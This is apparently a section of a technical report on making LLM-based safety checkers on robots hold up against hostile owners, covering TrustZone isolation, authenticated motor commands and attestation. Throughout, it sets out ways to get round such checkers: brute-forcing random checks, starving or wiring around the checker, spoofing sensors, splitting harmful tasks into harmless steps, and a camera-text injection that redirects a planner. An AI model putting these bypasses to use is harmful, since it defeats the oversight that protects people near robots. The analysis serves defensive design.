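Random checks deter people when getting caught is expensive. A passenger without a ticket risks a fine, but SCATE only blocks the false command, and the owner can send it again in the next period. If the checker inspects K of N commands at random, the chance that at least one false command gets through in n attempts is

1 − (K/N)ⁿ

On the rover, K/N is one half and there are five periods in a second, so an owner who repeats a forbidden command for one second has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. If the motor keeps its last accepted setting, that command stays in effect while the checker blocks the next few attempts. Hasan and Mohan acknowledge that an attacker could use brute force this way.

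SCATE randomly selects commands before it switches to the secure world, and it switches only for those it has selected. The rest go from Linux to the motors. An owner who controls Linux could presumably change the program so that it never selects any commands, and so avoid the checks without relying on luck.

A maker could penalise forbidden commands by having the robot lock itself after the first one until a service centre resets it. But the checker would then need to be almost free of false alarms, or it would disable honest customers' robots. Someone who needs only one harmful movement might accept the risk of a lockout anyway.

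Random checking is therefore a poor defence against owners, but a robot can probably do without it. A plan checker runs once per plan, not several times a second. RoboGuard already added several seconds to each task in the household tests, so another 66 ms would hardly matter. Even for motor commands, the rover's program could have sent all four to the secure world together and switched only once, which Hasan and Mohan suggest as future work. They also measured a switch of only 2 ms on a simulated microcontroller without Linux, which indicates that most of the 66 ms came from the software rather than TrustZone.

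### When Linux withholds service

In most TrustZone devices, secure programs run only when Linux schedules them. Arm explains that this design protects secrets but doesn't guarantee that the secure program will run. That is enough for copy-protected video, because an owner who blocks the secure program just can't watch the video.

The same arrangement can work for a checker that approves plans in advance. If the motors need its approval, an owner who denies it processor time gets a robot that doesn't move. The arrangement fails for a checker that has to step in during a movement, for instance when someone walks in front of the robot. An owner could let that checker approve the start of the movement and then give it no more processor time.

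*Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) describes a system that keeps secure programs running whatever Linux does. The system periodically interrupts Linux using a timer that only the secure world can set. Ringmaster's small operating system then selects what runs next. It treats Linux as one more task, which has to wait once it has used up its time budget.

Secure programs still need Linux for files and networking, because putting those drivers in the secure world would make it much larger. Ringmaster handles these requests through io_uring, a Linux feature that uses two queues in shared memory. The secure program puts a request in the first queue, continues its work, and checks the second queue later for the response. If Linux never responds, the program doesn't get the file or data it requested, but it loses no time waiting. Ringmaster has its own drivers for the devices that matter to safety.

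The researchers tested this on a drone with two computers, an autopilot that kept it stable and a Raspberry Pi 4 that planned its route. The Pi read a laser sensor and sent instructions to the autopilot over a serial cable. When the route planner ran as a normal Linux program, an attacker could kill it, and the drone failed to avoid an obstacle that appeared in its path during the flight. After moving the planner to the secure world, the researchers couldn't make the drone hit the obstacle even by crashing Linux.

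Ringmaster slowed data transfer by 0–3% in file and network tests. These tests were separate from the flights but used the same model of Raspberry Pi, and the secure program had a processor core to itself. Individual requests to Linux took about 1.2 to 3.5 times as long as normal, and a test that passed small pieces of data back and forth took 2.8 times as long. A plan checker makes few such requests, so the slowdown would probably be small.

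The main remaining difficulty for a checker is missing information. Ringmaster guarantees that the secure program will run, but the owner can still make Linux withhold the map. The checker needs a rule for that case, such as refusing new plans and stopping the robot when the map is more than a second old.

Neither SCATE nor Ringmaster has been tested against an attacker with physical access, such as a robot's owner. Hasan and Mohan exclude attacks that need physical access, and Habeeb and Chen assume that the attacker can't touch the chip or listen to the connections between chips. The drone's autopilot accepted commands from any program on the Pi that could use the serial cable, including a command that shut off the motors in flight. Ringmaster stopped Linux from using the cable, but an owner could unplug it and attach his own computer. The Raspberry Pi 4 also lacks the memory controller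 that TrustZone normally relies on, so the researchers had to separate the two worlds with another mechanism. The results for both systems are good evidence about malware and about owners who attack only through software.

### Flaws inside the secure world

An owner limited to software can still attack the secure world if the programs running there contain mistakes. *Not To Be Trusted* (2025), an account of research presented at a hacker conference that December, describes such an attack on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S phone. The researchers asked Xiaomi for developer access, as any owner could, waited a week and took control of the phone's normal world. From there they gained full control of the secure world without opening the case. They could then make the phone accept any PIN and extract the key that protected copyrighted video.

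They found four flaws:

1. A trusted application contained a memory error, which the chip's maker had already fixed in a newer version.
2. The phone still accepted the old version because its signature was valid and nothing checked its age.
3. That application had permissions it didn't need, and through another secure program they gave it access to all of the phone's memory.
4. A second secure program had a memory error that would have given the researchers another way in if the permissions had been correct.

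One phone is weak evidence of how common such flaws are, but a robot maker could easily repeat these mistakes. The flawed application installed keys, but the researchers used it to take control of the separate program that checked PINs. A plan checker that shares the secure world with key storage and video protection is exposed to flaws in both. The maker should remove every trusted application the robot doesn't need and give each of the others only the permissions it needs. Newer Arm processors can also divide the secure world into separate partitions, so the checker could have its own.

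The second flaw also shows that rollback protection for the boot software isn't enough. The phone loaded trusted applications from the normal world after start-up, so each one needed its own version check. An auditor can test a robot for the same flaw by trying to load an older signed copy of every trusted application, including the checker.

### Proving the small part correct

The usual reply to findings like these is that code in the secure world should be small enough to prove correct. Formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Verification used to take experts years, so few robot makers would have considered it.

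AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs ruled out crashes for any input of up to 64 MB. The proofs covered the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug couldn't invalidate them. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

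A finite-plan check like the one above could well be shorter than 18,000 instructions. A maker should want to prove at least that no message from Linux can corrupt the checker's memory, that the checker approves only plans that satisfy φ_safe, and that it always finishes within a fixed time. Claude's proofs were for RISC-V processors, so a TrustZone checker would need the same kind of work for Arm's instructions.

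The checker also depends on the operating system beneath it. Ringmaster's operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux, but Habeeb and Chen assume that the code is correct. Proving this would be harder than proving a library correct, because an operating system has to handle interrupts and several processor cores at once. The proof is probably still the best use of a maker's effort after the checker itself, since a flaw in the operating system would expose everything in the secure world.

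A proof covers only what somebody has written into the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove and under which assumptions becomes the hard part. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but the flaws in the Xiaomi phone support their argument. Proofs like Claude's could have caught the two memory errors, but would have caught the missing version check and the excessive permissions only if the specification had covered them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but points out that verified systems can still have bugs.

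For a plan checker, the largest gap is between φ_safe and actual safety. A verified checker would still have enforced the mistaken oven constraint. A proof also assumes that the processor carries out every instruction, but an owner with the right equipment may be able to make it skip one.

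## Making every motion pass through the checker

Even a checker that runs perfectly in the secure world can't make a robot safe if other computers can command the motors without going through it. *ROS2 Control*, a set of laboratory notes from the University of Southampton, describes such a robot, Unitree's Go2 robot dog. The lab's Go2 has two onboard computers, a Jetson that the researchers can log into and a locked controller that they can't, because Unitree did not give them the password.

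The lock has little effect on who can move the robot. A PC connected by an ordinary network cable can reach the message channels of both computers, and the robot moves as soon as the PC sends it a velocity. According to the notes, these commands have no built-in collision avoidance. An owner could presumably bypass any plan checker on the Jetson by sending commands straight to the locked controller, no matter how carefully the maker had signed and isolated the checker.

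He can also connect to the motors directly. iFixit's *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?* found a single main board in the dog, with a separate connector for each motor and labels on most of them. AIFITLAB's *Unitree GO-M8010-6 Motor User Manual* covers a closely related motor, which takes commands from any computer with a suitable adapter. Each command is a 16-byte message with the motor's number, an operating mode, and five values that set its torque, position, speed, stiffness and damping. None of these fields identifies the sender. Giving the secure world control of the motor port prevents Linux from sending such messages, but doesn't stop a second computer connected to the same wires.

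### What an authorisation has to contain

The remedy is to make the motor driver, the circuit that turns commands into current, power the motor only when the checker has authorised the motion. Some cars already authenticate messages between their parts. Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys From A 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) describes SecOC, a standard that adds a message authentication code (MAC) to messages on the car's internal network. The sender calculates this short value from the message and a secret key. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ.

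A MAC alone wouldn't be enough for a robot, because an owner could record a valid message and play it back later. A workable authorisation would look something like this:

A = (motor, session, counter, limits, expiry), sent together with MAC_K(A)

- K is the secret key. It should be different in every robot, so that an owner who extracts one can't control the rest of the fleet.
- The session is a random number that the driver picks each time it powers on, which makes yesterday's recordings useless.
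- The counter goes up with each authorisation. Without it, an owner could replace a strict new authorisation with a looser one that hasn't expired yet.
- The limits, or scope, say what the motor may do, such as a range of positions and a maximum speed and torque.
- The expiry is a time on the driver's own clock, so an owner who delays the message only shortens the authorisation.

When the last authorisation expires, the driver brings the motor to a safe stop by itself. The robot therefore stops if its owner cuts the cable to the checker, crashes the checker or starves it of processor time.

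*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) instead allows motion by default. It puts a small program between the navigation software and the wheels of a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled inspection robot. A separate safety program orders a stop when the laser scanner detects something within 5 cm. In laboratory tests with cones and barrels, the robot stopped every time. The researchers also proved that the small program sends only zero speeds once it has received a stop order, and otherwise forwards every command unchanged. This design is suited to preventing accidents, but it doesn't protect against an owner who shuts down the safety program, because the small program then receives no stop orders and forwards every command.

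The right kind of stop depends on the robot. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but an arm that loses power may drop its load, and a walking robot may fall on someone. The Unitree motor has a damping mode, which resists rotation more strongly the faster the joint turns, so a leg would sink instead of collapsing. Benjumea and colleagues point out that a robot stopped beside a hazard isn't necessarily safe. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as releasing a dangerous grip or returning to a marked safe position.

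A maker could instead attach a message authentication code (MAC) to every motor command, but the bus may not have enough bandwidth. On the Unitree motor's 4-megabit-per-second bus, a 16-byte command takes 40 microseconds. If twelve motors share a bus and each gets 1,000 commands a second, the commands fill 48% of it. Adding a 16-byte MAC to each command would raise that to 96% and leave almost no room for the motors' replies. Sending each motor a 64-byte authorisation ten times a second would add only about 2%. The driver could then follow unauthenticated commands, but only within the limits of the current authorisation.

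### Half a second against a thousand cycles

Motor commands come much faster than a language model can check anything. Suppose that each motor gets a new command 1,000 times a second and that a plan check takes half a second. Wang and colleagues measured 0.12 to 0.60 seconds for checkers that use a single fine-tuned safety model, so half a second is realistic. In driver cycles, the sequence is:

1. At cycle 10,000, the checker reads the sensors and starts its check.
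2. At cycle 10,500, it issues an authorisation, reads the sensors again and starts the next check.
3. At cycle 11,000, the next authorisation is ready.
4. At cycle 11,100, the earlier authorisation expires.

One authorisation therefore covers 600 cycles, with 500 for the next check and a margin of 100 so that the robot doesn't stop whenever a check runs slightly late. By the time the authorisation expires, the sensor readings behind it are 1.1 seconds old.

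Suppose someone steps out from behind a door just after cycle 10,000. The second check detects them, and at cycle 11,000 the checker does not renew the authorisation. It can also send an immediate stop order, but the owner may block it, so only the expiry at cycle 11,100 is certain. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.65 metres before the authorisation expires. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 0.75 seconds and 0.56 metres. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.6 metres in the same total time. The robot could therefore hit someone who was 4.8 metres away when they appeared.

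If the owner controls Linux, he can also use those cycles on purpose to send any commands within the authorised limits. At one turn per second, the speed in the motor manual's example, a joint can rotate 216 degrees in 600 cycles.

Because the language model is separate from the small formal check, a maker can shorten each authorisation by repeating only the check. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) gives timings for a system divided in a similar way. On a workstation graphics card, each round took 0.76 seconds for the language model and about 0.03 seconds for the formal check. A checker that repeated the check with the same formula could renew authorisations about 30 times a second and let each expire after 100 cycles. The readings would then never be more than about 0.13 seconds old, in which time the robot travels 20 cm. The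 secure world's processor would probably be slower than that workstation, so a maker would have to measure the time on the robot itself.

The fast test covers only people and objects that already have constraints in the formula. The language model must write a constraint for anything new, and until it does, the robot relies only on the simple laser-scanner rule.

### From "carry the box to the door" to joint commands

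Approving a robot's plan does not check the movements that carry it out. RoboGuard approves a `goto` command, but other software decides how the robot gets there. If a robot sends each of its twelve motors 1,000 commands a second and takes ten seconds to carry a box to the door, it sends 120,000 commands, and the plan check examines none of them. Even the "control-stage" checkers that Wang and colleagues tested, which inspect each action just before the robot carries it out, choose from 17 household skills and do not examine joint angles.

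*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) addresses part of this gap with a system called SafeGate, which turns each instruction it accepts into invariants, guards and abort conditions for the robot to monitor as it moves. For "carry the box to the door", an invariant might be that the load never tilts more than 20 degrees, a guard might be that the door is open before the robot enters, and an abort condition might be that a person comes within a metre. Each of these is much easier to compare with sensor readings than the original instruction.

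A single motor driver can't apply most such conditions. Consider an arm with two half-metre segments. With shoulder angle θ₁ and elbow angle θ₂, the hand reaches this far towards a walkway:

x = 0.5 cos θ₁ + 0.5 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

Suppose the hand's x position must not exceed 0.8 metres. With both angles at zero, the arm is straight and x is 1 metre, which is too far. If only the shoulder turns 90 degrees, x is zero, and if only the elbow bends 90 degrees, x is 0.5 metres. An elbow angle of zero is therefore safe or unsafe depending on the shoulder angle, which the elbow's driver doesn't measure. The maker needs a small program in the secure world that reads all the joint angles, calculates where the hand can go before the next authorisation, and sets each driver's limits to match.

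The limits also have to apply to what the motor does, because the fields in the command can be misleading. The Unitree motor combines the five values in its command into a torque:

τ = τ_ff + k_p(p_des − p) + k_d(ω_des − ω)

Here τ_ff is the requested torque, p and ω are the actual position and speed, p_des and ω_des are the requested ones, and k_p and k_d are the stiffness and damping. An owner can set τ_ff to zero, request a position two radians away with a stiffness of 0.5, and get a torque of 1 newton metre from a stationary motor, which the gearbox raises to about 6. A driver that limited only τ_ff would allow this.

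Checking joint commands can't replace checking the plan, because the arm makes much the same movements whether a box contains books or explosives. A maker who wants to prevent both collisions and misuse needs both checks, and the drivers should require both to pass.

### AuthGuard-R and whose orders it enforces

AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, requires two gates to approve every action before the robot performs it. A safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe, and an authorisation gate checks whether it belongs to the mission the user signed.

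In one example, a hospital robot has orders to deliver medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera reads a notice saying that the station has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The planner changes the route, and a safety gate allows the change because the new route is as safe as the old one. The authorisation gate rejects the change because the signed destination is still 101 and text from a camera can't alter it.

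The signed mission lists the permitted actions, objects, regions and numerical limits. It also includes an expiry time, a one-time number to prevent reuse, and the robot's identity, so that a mission for a small delivery robot won't work on an industrial arm. The gate can verify the signature once and then compare each action with the stored mission, which takes little more computation than looking up items in a list. A motor authorisation could use much the same format.

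In 240 attack trials, the planners produced 109 actions outside the signed mission, and the gate rejected all of them. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, produced 86 of these and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 23, in 120 trials each. The gate also accepted all seven legitimate actions in a separate test. Because the gate makes a fixed comparison, these results mainly show that the program does what its designers intended. In one early run, the mission allowed the robot to return to base but left out the condition that its battery had to be low, and the gate accepted an unwanted return.

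Chepuri and Srivastava tested AuthGuard-R only up to the gate's decision and have yet to connect it to a full simulator or to the software that runs a robot. They list the components they trust: the program that compiles missions, the key store, the authorisation gate, the encoder that puts missions in a standard form, the register of used missions, the clock, the software that estimates the robot's state, the safety gate and the emergency controller. An owner could, for instance, restore an old copy of the robot's storage and make a used mission valid again. To prevent this, they recommend stable storage, a counter that only goes up or a trusted remote record.

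A larger difficulty is that the user signs the mission, and the user of a privately owned robot is usually its owner or someone who works for the owner. The authorisation gate protects the user's orders against a manipulated planner, but it doesn't limit what the user can order. Only the safety gate can do that, and only if the maker controls its rules and the drivers refuse commands that haven't passed it.

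### The Asimov Box

In *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots*, a set of slides from April, Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) of Princeton University assume that the operator may be the attacker. They borrow an idea from nuclear arms control, where an inspector may need to confirm that a container holds a warhead while the host country wants to keep the design secret. The inspection equipment can have two separate halves, with parts from both parties.

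The Asimov Box divides a robot's control system in a similar way. On the "black side", a language model turns the operator's instructions into a sequence of motor commands. The sequence travels over a one-way link to the "red side", which applies the rules and may amend the commands before passing them on. The red side never receives the operator's prompt. RoboGuard also keeps the prompt away from the model that writes its constraints, but does so in software on one computer. The one-way link also prevents the black side from receiving replies that could reveal how the rules work, although an operator can still watch what the robot does.

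Amending a sequence is riskier than refusing it. If the red side deletes one forbidden step from a cooking task, the remaining steps might leave a burner on, so the red side would have to recheck the whole sequence.

KnowDanger, the group's checking program, handles cases where the right answer depends on something the robot can't see. In the slides' example, the operator tells the robot to put a metal cube, which may be aluminium or uranium, in a shipping container. KnowDanger first finds the interpretations it can't rule out at a chosen confidence level, such as 90%, then uses a knowledge base to discard the unreasonable ones. An earlier method asked the user for help if several remained. That is little use if the user is the attacker, so KnowDanger can order a physical test. It does so only if the chance of changing the decision, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the cost of the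 test. For the cube, a scale is quick and decisive, because a 5 cm cube weighs about 340 grams in aluminium and 2.4 kilograms in uranium. KnowDanger drops any plan that is unsafe or that it can't verify, and gives no explanation.

Glaser and colleagues demonstrated KnowDanger on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, with a scale and a Geiger counter. They give no number of trials, success rate or test against someone trying to cheat. The two-sided hardware is still a concept, and they don't explain in their slides how the motors would tell the red side's commands from those of a computer the operator has wired in. Without a way to do this, the operator could bypass the box as easily as any other checker. If the motor drivers accepted only authenticated commands, the red side would be a sensible place to keep the key.

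### Reprogramming or replacing the drivers

Authenticated commands protect the robot only as well as the driver protects its program and key. In 2026, the engineer Thomas Flayols tested this protection on the Go2's motor, which has its own small processor. Unitree had removed the chips' markings and encrypted the program. According to Hackaday's *Unitree GO-M8018-6 Motor Reverse Engineering*, Flayols identified the chips with the help of an X-ray machine, recovered the encryption key and ran his own software on the motor's processor.

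His software is still basic. In a forum post, *Unitree Go2 / GO-M8018-6 motor as an open FOC platform?*, he says that so far he has driving the coils, measuring current and position, reporting over the bus and some early experiments in smooth control working. He wants people to be able to use the motors outside Unitree's robots, and one of his aims is to make the motors behave more safely when commands stop arriving.

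Flayols did not have to defeat an authorisation check, because the motor had none. But even if a motor had one, an owner who can replace the driver's program can leave the check out and publish that version for everyone with the same motor. The sister motor accepts new software over the same wires as its commands. The manual warns that software of unknown origin can cause injury or burn out the motor, which suggests that the motor may not reject such software.

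A maker could use a driver chip with secure boot and a closed debug port, which would make the motor harder to reprogram but more expensive. The processor in the Go2's motor is small, and Flayols notes that it has little room for general-purpose control software. It could probably calculate a few MACs a second. Digital signatures would spare the driver from storing a secret key, but they take far more computation. With MACs, the driver verifies an authorisation using the same key that created it, so anyone who extracts the key can forge authorisations. Hackaday reports that two researchers have already extracted such keys from a car, taking the SecOC keys from a RAV4 Prime's power-steering unit so that people could run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on that model.

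An owner who can't reprogram a motor driver can still replace it. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the motor is a set of coils that turns with any suitable current. The maker can at least prevent partial replacement by having the checker authorise movement only when every driver has proved its identity. The owner of a robot dog would then have to replace all twelve drivers and find new software to make it walk, which is a substantial job, at least until someone publishes a design.

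Tying drivers to one robot also makes legitimate repairs harder. Toyota's *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020) tells mechanics that certain replacement control units can't communicate on the car's network until someone writes the security key to them. A robot maker would need a similar service, and anyone with access to it could also pair a modified driver with the robot.

Some changes are purely mechanical. A limit of one turn per second applies to the shaft, whatever the owner has attached to it. If the owner fits wheels of twice the diameter, the robot travels at twice the authorised speed while every motor driver stays within its limits.

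### False sensor data

An owner can give the checker a map with no people on it without modifying the motors or drivers. If the laser scanner sends its readings over the robot's network without authentication, another computer can send a recording of an empty room instead.

The maker can protect sensor readings the same way as motor commands, by having each sensor add a MAC and a counter. This proves that the readings are new and came from the right sensor, but not that they are accurate. The owner can put a photograph in front of the camera, cover part of the scanner or move the scanner to a different place on the robot. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge a similar limit. If the robot's location estimate places it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, a correct gate may approve an action in the wrong room.

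Missing readings matter as much as false ones. In *Safe-ROS*, the safety program and the navigation software share one scanner, and the safety program reacts only to a reading below 5 cm. If an owner disconnected the scanner from the safety program, the program would never trigger a stop. A checker should treat missing readings as it treats an outdated map, by letting the authorisation expire.

It can also compare sensors that are hard to deceive together. If the wheel sensors register movement but the accelerometer and camera don't, the robot should stop. The physical tests in KnowDanger use the same principle, because an owner who disguises a cube's appearance must also disguise its weight. But the owner can also tamper with the scale, and each extra sensor needs its own protection.

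Adding a camera may even make the checker worse. Wang and colleagues tested two safety models with and without an unaltered image of the scene, and both missed more attacks with it. Llama Guard missed 44% of attacks when it checked the plan from text alone and 66% when it also had the image. The researchers suspect that ordinary household scenery made the instructions seem harmless, and warn that images also give attackers another way to mislead the model.

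### Harmful tasks in harmless steps

Finally, an owner can leave the hardware and sensors untouched and give the robot a series of instructions, each acceptable on its own. *RoboSafe* (2025) tested checkers on household tasks in which the danger comes from the order of the steps. In one, the robot turns on a stove and then picks up a knife to slice an apple, leaving the stove unattended. Earlier checkers did badly on such tasks, with scores as low as about 10%. *RoboSafe* does better by reviewing recent actions as well as the next one. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, however, it blocked most harmless tasks and added almost 23 seconds to each.

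Temporal logic can deal with danger that develops within one plan. The constraint `G(turn_on(stove) -> F(turn_off(stove)))` rules out any plan that leaves the stove on. But an owner who wants to block an emergency exit can have the robot bring ten boxes, one at a time, in ten separate plans. No single box blocks the exit, so a checker that examines each plan on its own approves all ten.

To catch this, the checker has to keep a record of what the robot has already done, or check how much room is left at the exit before each delivery. That record needs the same protection as AuthGuard-R's register of used missions, or the owner can erase it by restoring an old copy of the storage. He can also divide the work among several robots or carry the last box himself.

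## Proving to an outside party that the checker is running

A robot's maker sends it updates, customers let it into their buildings, and a company's server may run the language model that plans its tasks. Any of these parties could refuse to deal with the robot until they see evidence that its plan checker is running. Attestation provides that evidence in a report signed with a key tied to the robot's hardware.

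### A robot at a hospital door

The usual terms come from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as an informational document, not a formal standard. The attester is the device that reports on itself. A verifier examines the report, and a relying party uses the verifier's conclusion to decide whether to grant the device's request. Manufacturers usually act as both the endorser, which vouches for the device's hardware and keys, and the reference value provider, which lists the hashes of approved software.

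Suppose a delivery robot arrives at a hospital that admits only robots with an up-to-date plan checker. The hospital's door controller is the relying party, and the robot's maker runs the verifier.

1. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the robot through the door controller.
2. The robot's TPM, a component that stores measurements and signs reports about them, signs the nonce together with its record of the start-up.
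3. The robot returns the signed record, a log of the programs it measured, and a certificate for its key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then recalculates the record from the log and compares each hash with the maker's list.
5. The verifier sends a signed result to the door controller, which applies the hospital's own rules and opens the door or leaves it shut.

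The nonce stops an owner from replaying a report that the robot made before he changed its software.

Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, because the hospital sends the robot's evidence to someone else to check, as an employer might do with a job applicant's details. In their passport model, the robot goes to the verifier first, collects a signed result and shows it to each party that needs proof. The hospital then needs no connection to the maker, but it has to accept a result that may be hours old.

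### Recording the start-up

Secure boot stops a robot whose software fails a check. Measured boot lets the robot carry on but keeps a record, so that somebody else can judge it later. Each program calculates the hash of the next one before starting it, and adds that hash to a register in the TPM. No program can write a value of its choice to the register. It can only ask the TPM to extend it:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ H(next program))

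A platform configuration register (PCR) starts at zero when the power comes on. After it records three programs with hashes m₁, m₂ and m₃, it contains H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). If the owner changes the second program, the final value changes, and nobody knows a practical way to restore the original value by recording more hashes. A tampered bootloader can record false hashes for the programs it loads, but the program that loaded it has already recorded the bootloader's own hash.

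On a Jetson, the first bootloaders run before the TPM is ready. They save their hashes in a log, and once the TPM starts, it extends its registers from that log. The accuracy of the early part of the record therefore depends on secure boot having blocked any tampered bootloader.

The record may also omit the checker. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* lists bootloaders, firmware and the kernel among the components measured boot covers. To include the checker, a maker must have the kernel measure the checker's code, rules and weights, or measure an initrd that contains the top hash of the checker's partition.

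### Where the signing key comes from

A TPM on its own chip comes with an endorsement key that identifies it and the chip maker's certificate for that key. Jetson modules can instead use a firmware TPM, which is a trusted application running in OP-TEE. This TPM has no certificate until the robot maker or a contractor provides one.

The key starts from a fuse value called KDK0, a secret 256-bit random number that differs on every chip. The start-up software puts it through a key derivation function (KDF), a calculation that nobody can practically run backwards:

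- Silicon_ID = KDF(KDK0, serial number)
- TPM seed = KDF(Silicon_ID, constant)
- root seed = KDF(TPM seed, constant)
- endorsement seed = KDF(root seed, serial number, factory random number)

The TPM generates its endorsement key from the endorsement seed. It can then create other keys for signing reports, and a verifier can use the endorsement key to confirm that those keys belong to this TPM. OP-TEE receives the TPM seed but not KDK0, so an owner who broke into OP-TEE might learn the robot's TPM keys but shouldn't be able to recover the fuse value.

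In the factory, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A secure server generates KDK0, the serial number and the factory random number for each robot, and works out the endorsement key.
2. A certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to the TPM and signs a certificate for it.
3. The factory burns KDK0 into the fuses and puts the certificate and the factory random number in an encrypted file on the robot.
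4. The server deletes KDK0.
5. After the robot first starts, a provisioning tool copies the certificate into the TPM's permanent storage.

Anyone who kept KDK0 and the factory random number could calculate the robot's private key on a laptop and sign any report, so an auditor should ask for evidence that these values were deleted. The auditor should also check who issued the robot's certificate. NVIDIA supplies a script that simulates a certificate authority, which makers are meant to replace with a connection to a real one, and its sample certificate names "fTPM CA Sim" as the issuer. If a production robot's certificate names the same issuer, no independent party has vouched for the key.

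Software updates can break the link between key and certificate. Between versions 36.4.4 and 38.4 of its Jetson software, NVIDIA changed how the TPM generates RSA endorsement keys, one of the two types it supports. A robot updated to the newer version gets a different RSA key, so its old certificate no longer matches. NVIDIA lets makers keep the old TPM program, switch to the other key type or issue new certificates. If a maker overlooks this change, thousands of its robots could fail attestation at once, even though nobody has tampered with them.

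Thor also supports the firmware TPM, although one edition of the manual listed only Orin modules. A reply in noah538's forum thread, *Does THOR support fTPM*, called the omission a documentation error. Thor has a fuse setting for the feature, so a maker should decide whether to use the feature before burning the SecurityMode fuse.

### What happens after the programs load

The nonce proves that the TPM signed the report after receiving the question. It does not show when the measurements were taken, which may have been at a start-up several weeks ago. If the owner takes over a program while it is running, the TPM's registers do not change.

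A robot compromised through the initrd flaw that Kaiser described would still have produced a clean attestation report, because the script that ran the owner's commands was NVIDIA's own and on the approved list. Once the flaw is public, the verifier can remove that version from the list, and a robot whose owner has refused the update will fail its next check. Rollback protection on an offline robot can't catch an owner who refuses the update.

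Some researchers have tried to attest what a program does as well as what it contains. Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes (2023), in *ISC-FLAT*, describe control flow attestation, which adds small pieces of code to a program so that the secure world logs every jump from one block of instructions to another. A verifier compares the log with a map of permitted jumps. If an attacker exploits a memory error to run existing instructions in a new order, the program's hash stays the same, but the log contains jumps that the map doesn't permit.

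Earlier versions of this method could miss skipped instructions. When an interrupt pauses a program in the middle of a block, a malicious interrupt routine can resume it further on without changing the log. For a checker, the skipped instructions might be the ones that compare a plan with φ_safe. *ISC-FLAT* prevents this by having the secure world save the place where the program stopped and confirm that it resumes there. The prototype runs on a small microcontroller, the kind of chip found in a motor driver. Logging every jump on a Jetson that runs Linux and a language model would be far harder, so a maker would do better to attest only the small formal check this way.

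### A guardrail with a receipt

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested attestation on a guardrail, a program much like a plan checker. The developer of an online AI agent promises that the guardrail screens the agent's answers. The user can't see the developer's server, so the developer could leave the guardrail out without the user knowing.

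In their design, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles everything that goes into or comes out of the agent. The wrapper runs in a trusted execution environment, which records its hash, m, when it loads. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, inside the wrapper. For each question x and response r, the hardware signs a document containing m and

d = H(x, r)

The user calculates m from the published code and d from the conversation, and compares both with the signed document. Because d covers the response, the developer can't attach a genuine document to an answer that never went through the guardrail. A robot could similarly sign a hash of the map and the plan, so that a relying party knows this particular plan passed the checker.

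The researchers simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials show that the hashes and signatures work, but they don't test whether someone can break into the hardware or extract its key.

Running in the protected environment made the guardrails and the agent 25–38% slower. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. This delay would hardly matter for a robot's plan check, which takes half a second or more, but it would be too long for motor authorisations sent ten times a second. A robot could attest once at startup, use the result to establish a shared key with the motor drivers, and authenticate everything after that with message authentication codes (MACs), which take much less computation.

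The guardrail itself was mediocre. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 on a set of chatbot conversations. Its precision on unsafe content was 0.59, meaning that 41% of what it flagged was harmless, and its recall was 0.54, meaning that it missed 46% of what was unsafe. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A user could therefore receive an unsafe answer along with valid proof that the guardrail had approved it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Verification requires publishing the guardrail, which also lets a malicious developer test prompts against it until he finds a jailbreak. Jin and colleagues suggest that users demand proof of guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends. The owner of a site where robots work could likewise demand a particular checker instead of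 accepting whichever one the maker installed.

Two features of the experiment make it an easier case than a robot. First, the wrapper called Llama Guard over the internet, so the attestation covered the code that made the call, not the model itself. A robot that relies on a server to write its safety constraints would have the same limitation. Second, the protected environment ran in an Amazon data centre, and the researchers chose to trust Amazon. The developer under suspicion rented the machine and had no physical access to it, whereas a robot's owner can take the robot apart.

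### Which robot is answering

An owner could buy two robots of the same model and unlock only one. When a door controller challenges the unlocked robot, that robot forwards the nonce to the other, which returns a genuine report. Researchers call this a cuckoo attack. *simTPM* (2019) credits the computer scientist Bryan Parno with first describing it. The attack doesn't require breaking a key or a signature, and the owner may not need a whole second robot, since the main computer from a damaged one might be enough.

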